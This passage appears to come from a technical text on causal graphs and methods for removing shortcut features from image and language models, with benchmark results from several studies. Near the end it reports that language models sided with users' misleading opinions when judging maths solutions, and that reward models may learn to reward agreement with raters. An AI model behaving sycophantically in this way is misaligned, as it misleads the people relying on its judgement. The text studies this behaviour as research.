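Here the disease and the scanner both shape the image, and the bidirected edge stands for whatever links them, such as how ill the patient is. The modeller also assumes that the image contains some part X* that the disease affects and the scanner does not. Nobody has to say which pixels make it up. The joint distribution is then

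P(Y) · P(A | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, A)

and only the second factor may change between hospitals. A predictor that depends on X* alone has the same expected loss at all of them, because its predictions and the labels depend only on the first and third factors.

The modeller cannot observe X*, but d-separation gives a condition that every function of X* satisfies. Two paths connect X* to the attribute. The path X* → X ← A has a collider at X, so it is blocked. The path X* ← Y ↔ A is open until we condition on the label. The output of a good predictor must therefore be independent of the attribute given the label:

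f(X) ⟂ A | Y

The modeller can check this with ordinary records. Among patients with pneumonia, the model should flag the same share of portable images as fixed ones, and the same must hold among patients without pneumonia.

### The direction of the arrow matters

A common way to test a language model is to change something irrelevant in a sentence, such as the gender of its subject, and see whether the prediction changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a predictor as counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its output would have been the same had only that attribute been different. Ordinary datasets never contain both versions of the same text, so they look for independences that every such predictor must satisfy. These depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

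In one of their examples, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and the film's genre is the attribute. The reviewer writes the text to express an opinion, so the label causes the text. The causal graph is the same as in the X-ray example, and the model's output must be independent of genre given the rating.

In another example, a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and the attribute is how positive the review is. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Suppose book reviews tend to be more positive and people who buy books are quicker to vote. The path from X* to the attribute is X* → Y ↔ A, with a collider at the label. This path is blocked unless we condition on the label, so the model's output must be independent of the attribute overall.

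The association can also come from selection, for example if a dataset only includes reviews that were either positive or popular. Inclusion is then a common effect of the label and the attribute, and the records are conditioned on it, which opens the path between them.

| How the data arise | Condition on the output |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | independent of the attribute given the label |
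| Input causes label, hidden common cause, no selection | independent of the attribute |
| Input causes label, selection, no hidden common cause | independent of the attribute given the label |

The last row also requires the assumption that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know X* and the attribute, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

The X-ray example shows how imposing the wrong condition does harm. A model that judges by the shadow flags 73% of the portable images and 17% of the others because most portable images come from patients with pneumonia. A modeller who required equal rates overall would reject this model, although its errors don't depend on how hospitals use their scanners. To equalise the rates, the network would have to rely less on the shadow, or give less weight to a shadow on a portable image than to the same shadow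 on a fixed one. The second option makes the model depend on the scanner, which is what the modeller was trying to prevent.

### Training towards an independence

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that measures how far apart the distributions of the model's outputs are for different values of the attribute. The distance they use is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The unconditional penalty compares the distributions once, over all the data, while the conditional penalty compares them separately for each label and adds up the results.

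They tested both on BERT, a pretrained language model, using clothing reviews from Amazon. In the first test, where the label causes the text, they planted a signal by changing common words in some reviews, for example replacing "the" with "thexxxxx", so that the change was associated with the review score. After training, they switched the signal in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced the rate of changed predictions to 1.4%, while the unconditional penalty reached 2.8% at best. A strong unconditional penalty also made the model much less accurate.

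The second test used natural text. The model predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing", a label that again affects the text, and the attribute was the review's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was with no penalty, as the X-ray example would suggest.

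They also changed the strength of the link between label and sentiment from training to testing. When the task was to predict helpfulness, a model trained the ordinary way did worse than guessing once the link had reversed strongly enough. In both directions, the penalty that matched the graph gave the best accuracy after the shift, though it slightly lowered accuracy in the training environment.

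A model can satisfy the condition and still depend on the attribute, because the condition concerns the distribution of outputs across many texts, while counterfactual invariance concerns each text. The theory also assumes that the share of each label stays the same. If pneumonia becomes more common, even a model that uses only X* gives the wrong probabilities, as under label shift.

The invariant predictor is also not always minimax. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Enthusiasm affects the length, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore length, even if it predicts helpfulness well in every environment. The invariant and minimax predictors coincide if the association between attribute and label is purely spurious, no combination of attribute and label is completely predictable,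 and the part of the text related to both the attribute and the label adds no information.

### No single condition fits every shift

Many methods for training on several environments impose the same independence on every dataset. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this cannot always work. They distinguish attributes that are independent of the label from those linked to it because the label causes the attribute, because the two share a hidden cause, or because of selection. No single independence holds in all four cases, so any method that relies on one will produce an unstable predictor on some dataset.

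They compared the possible conditions on photographs of toys in five categories. In the two training environments, the lighting matched the toy's category 90% and 95% of the time. In the test environment, lighting and category were unrelated.

| Condition on the model's output | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| independent of lighting given the environment | 76.2% |
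| independent of lighting given the category | 79.7% |
| independent of lighting given the category and the environment | 85.4% |

The graph implies the last condition. The fourth also looks right, but each environment contained different toys, so the toys' shapes were associated with the environment, and through it with the lighting. Conditioning on the environment blocks that path. On images of handwritten digits, where all the environments drew from the same set of digits, adding the environment made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

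In this experiment, even the wrong conditions beat ordinary training. But accuracy fell below 40% as Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of the wrong penalty, which did not happen with the right one.

Their method, CACM, requires the user to specify how each attribute is related to the label, and it derives the penalties from those relationships. In one test, the colour of a digit agreed with its label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Ordinary training reached 31% accuracy, the best of the 14 alternatives 50% and CACM 70%. Random errors in the labels limited the achievable accuracy to 75%. When the digits' rotation changed too, CACM reached only 54%, barely better than guessing between two classes.

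These comparisons favour CACM in two ways. Kaur and colleagues chose every method's settings using data from the test distribution, which a modeller would not normally have. In the tests on digits and toys, CACM was also given each image's colour or lighting, while the other methods were given only the environment it came from. The comparison was fairer on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, where all the methods had the same information. Accuracy there on the worst combination of bird and background was 84.5% for CACM and 78.5% for the next best method.

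The user only has to know the kind of relationship between the label and each attribute, not draw a full graph. But in general, one can't tell from the data alone whether causation, a common cause or selection links an attribute to the label, so somebody has to know how the data arose.

### Reweighting images

A modeller can also remove the association between label and attribute from the training data. Makar and colleagues weight each image by

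P(Y) · P(A) / P(Y, A)

In the X-ray example, this gives a weight of 0.56 to patients with the usual scanner for their condition and 5 to the rest. In the weighted data, half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it have a portable image. The weighting is the counterpart of graph surgery because it deletes the edge Y ↔ A.

Once the edge is deleted, the only path left between X* and the attribute runs through the collider at the image, so the output should now be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. Makar and colleagues train with both the weights and a penalty that enforces this independence. Weights alone give unstable estimates, and without the weights the edge remains, so the penalty enforces the wrong condition.

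They tested the method on real chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They discarded most of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, pneumonia was equally common in both sexes. The table gives the average AUROC over five repetitions (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | No shift | Shift |
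|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unconditional penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method did best after the shift and lost almost nothing when there was no shift. Something besides the shortcut must have held back ordinary training, because with these proportions a rule using only the patient's sex would score about 0.86 without a shift, well above the network's 0.71. The network's score also varied a lot between repetitions, so part of the gain may come from steadier training.

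The conditional penalty is also valid under this graph, but it did worse. Makar and colleagues suspect that it was estimated poorly. Training uses small batches of images, and the conditional penalty splits each batch by both label and attribute, which leaves few images in the rare groups.

In a separate test with bird photographs, the background was unrelated to the bird in the training data, so there was no shortcut to remove. The penalised models still did better than the others, both with and without a shift. The penalty builds in the fact that the background is irrelevant, so the network doesn't have to learn this from a limited number of images.

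### Editing the input

Another option is to change the attribute itself and see what the model predicts then. Some researchers add edited copies to the training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, apply the edits when the model is already in use, which requires no retraining and no labelled data:

1. Name the shortcut and list its possible values.
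2. For each text, make one copy per value, changing only the words that express the shortcut.
3. Ask the model for a prediction on each copy.
4. Average the predictions.

Counterfactual normalization similarly calculated the blood pressure a patient would have had without the drug. Here a language model or a simple rule writes the counterfactual text, so nobody needs an equation for how the shortcut affects the text.

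In the X-ray example, if an editor could restyle an image, the ordinary model would give a lung with a shadow 99% in the portable style and 47% in the other, an average of 73%. It would give a lung without a shadow 67% and 2%, an average of 35%. The correct figures are 89% and 18%, so the plain average ranks the patients correctly but understates the difference between them. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights gives the same ranking, and so the same AUROC, as the best shortcut-invariant predictor.

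To get the probabilities right as well, each copy must be weighted by how often its shortcut value occurred among training cases with the same relevant content. In the hospital's data, 81% of the images with a shadow were portable, so the weighted average is 0.81 × 99% + 0.19 × 47% = 89%. Users of a language model don't have its training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate how common each edited copy was from the probability the model assigns to its text. This estimate is valid only under strong assumptions. Their method uses the plain average if it finds signs that the assumptions fail, such as nearly all the weight going to the same shortcut value every time.

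They tested it on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The other was to tell from a biography whether a person was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was gender. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong link between shortcut and label, then tested them on data with the link reversed. They also tested the models without fine-tuning. The table gives the average AUROC.

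| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Biographies, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Biographies, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Averaging over edits | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | – | – |

The edits brought the fine-tuned models close to those trained on balanced data. The 0.61 for maths without fine-tuning is not much better than guessing, probably because models of this size judge maths solutions poorly once they can no longer rely on the user's opinion.

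### What the benchmarks found

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a common testing framework for image models that train on several environments. According to Kaur and colleagues, the leading methods did not improve on ordinary training in these tests. Studies in 2022 sorted the datasets by type of shift and found that different methods did well on different types, but none on all of them. Kaur and colleagues' theorem offers an explanation, since a method with a fixed condition must fail on some of the shifts.

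*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends DomainBed to text and to one specific shift. Training data often combine several sources, and the label may be more common in one than in another. For example, one hospital might contribute notes only from patients whom staff suspected of drug abuse. A model can then use that hospital's writing style as a shortcut for predicting drug abuse. When the hospital later sends notes from all its patients, the model overestimates drug abuse there. Tan and colleagues call this kind of change a provenance shift.

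The toolkit resamples a dataset to create any chosen association between source and label. In the experiments, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had positive labels. The test sets ranged from a stronger association to a reversed one, while the overall share of positive labels stayed at half. Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy on its worst group (a combination of source and label), and repeated the training five times.

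The table shows the accuracy on the worst-served group when the link was exactly reversed, for some of the 18 methods compared. The tasks were to detect mentions of drug abuse, predict deaths and detect hate speech.

| Method | Drug abuse | Deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Discarding records until source and label are unrelated | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
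| Repeating records to the same end | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LISA (mixes pairs of examples) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| CDANN (independence given the label) | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Balancing the data worked best, and discarding records worked at least as well as repeating them. The more elaborate methods improved little on ordinary training. When predicting deaths, even the best methods were wrong more than half the time for the group they predicted least accurately. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, where the attribute was sex, race or text genre.

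The CDANN result is awkward for the graph-based approach. Tan and colleagues derive from their graph that the right objective is independence given the label. CDANN aims for this independence, but on average it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Either the method did not achieve the independence, or achieving it removed too much useful information. Tan and colleagues observe that texts from different sources remained apart in the networks' internal representations, and that penalties could not easily bring them together.

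When there is a single attribute with two values, a modeller can largely do without a causal graph, given a record of where each text came from and a willingness to discard some data. But balancing the data also follows from the graph, because it removes the edge Y ↔ A, just as Makar and colleagues' weights do. The modeller still has to decide what to balance. Balancing on a cause of the label, such as age when predicting deaths, would hide useful information from the model. The benchmark's designers had already made that decision by choosing the source as the attribute.

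Tan and colleagues found that the size of the shift predicted a model's accuracy after the shift, with a linear fit explaining 86% to 97% of the variation on the three main tasks. Accuracy in the training environment did not predict it, even when measured on the worst-served group. They recommend that developers test a model on a series of artificially shifted datasets before using it, then monitor the link between source and label to estimate its performance. All the shifts in the study came from resampling, so it did not test whether the linear relationship also holds for shifts that arise naturally.

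The earlier benchmarks may have been poor tests of methods that remove shortcuts. Researchers have often found that the models most accurate in training are also the most accurate elsewhere. On a dataset where that holds, removing a shortcut lowers accuracy in both places. A benchmark can show the benefit of removing a shortcut only if its shift is large enough to make the shortcut misleading.

### Do large pretrained models still need this?

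Even without a graph, a model trained on enough varied data might learn to ignore shortcuts. In the X-ray example, a network also trained on images from many hospitals with different scanning policies would gain less from relying on the scanner. Pfister and colleagues worked out this effect for pooled regression, where the weight on an unstable feature shrinks as the training environments become more varied.

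The experiments in this section only partly support that. BERT had been pretrained on general text, and the models for the toys, birds and X-rays on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They still picked up shortcuts when researchers trained them further on biased data. Varied pretraining therefore doesn't protect a model if a developer then fine-tunes it on one hospital's records.

Matton and colleagues' models without fine-tuning are a better test of pretraining itself, and their results differed by task. On the biographies, the AUROC was still 0.76 after the link between gender and occupation was reversed, and editing out gender added only 0.03, so the models relied little on it. On the maths task, the AUROC was 0.11 when the users' opinions were misleading, which means that the models nearly always ranked a wrong solution above a correct one because they sided with the user (sycophancy).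 These models are small, and the experiment does not show how the much larger ones now in use would behave.

Scale is least likely to help when the training signal rewards the shortcut. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score possible answers. The rater reads the answer before rating it, so the text causes the label, as with the helpfulness votes. If answers that agree with the rater get higher ratings only because of some hidden common cause, the graph gives a condition that removes the dependence. If raters like being agreed with, agreement is a cause of the rating, and a reward model that predicts ratings accurately will reward agreement however much data it has. Removing the dependence then requires deciding what the ratings should measure. Veitch and colleagues make the general point that the analyst must judge which associations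 count as spurious for a given purpose.

### Who names the attribute?

These methods remove only the shortcuts that somebody has named. A network that Makar and colleagues trained to ignore a patient's sex could still use the style of the scanner. They suggest looking for possible shortcuts with tools that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on, but someone who knows the field still has to judge which of those parts are shortcuts.

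The methods also differ in the labels they need. Penalties, weights and balanced sampling need the attribute, or a good proxy, for every training example, but not when the model is in use. Editing needs no labels, but it needs an editor that changes only the attribute. Removing an opinion from the end of a maths problem is easy, but changing the gender in a biography took a separate language model, which may also alter the style or length of the text.

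If experts can name and record the relevant content, such as the shadow on the lungs, the modeller can apply the graph directly to the resulting table. Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, trains a compressed representation using only the target's Markov blanket. In a simulated example where the target's link to many misleading proxies reversed in the new environment, this model explained 82% of the variation in the target, while the version that used every variable did far worse than predicting the average. The method requires measuring every variable in the blanket, which takes most of the effort when the data are images or text.

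Balancing the data quickly gets harder as more attributes are named. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label give 2,048 combinations to balance, and many will have few or no examples. Tan and colleagues raise the same problem for a single attribute with many rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, and note that some of the methods do not extend naturally to continuous attributes such as pollution levels. So far, nearly all the experiments have removed one or two attributes that the researchers chose in advance.
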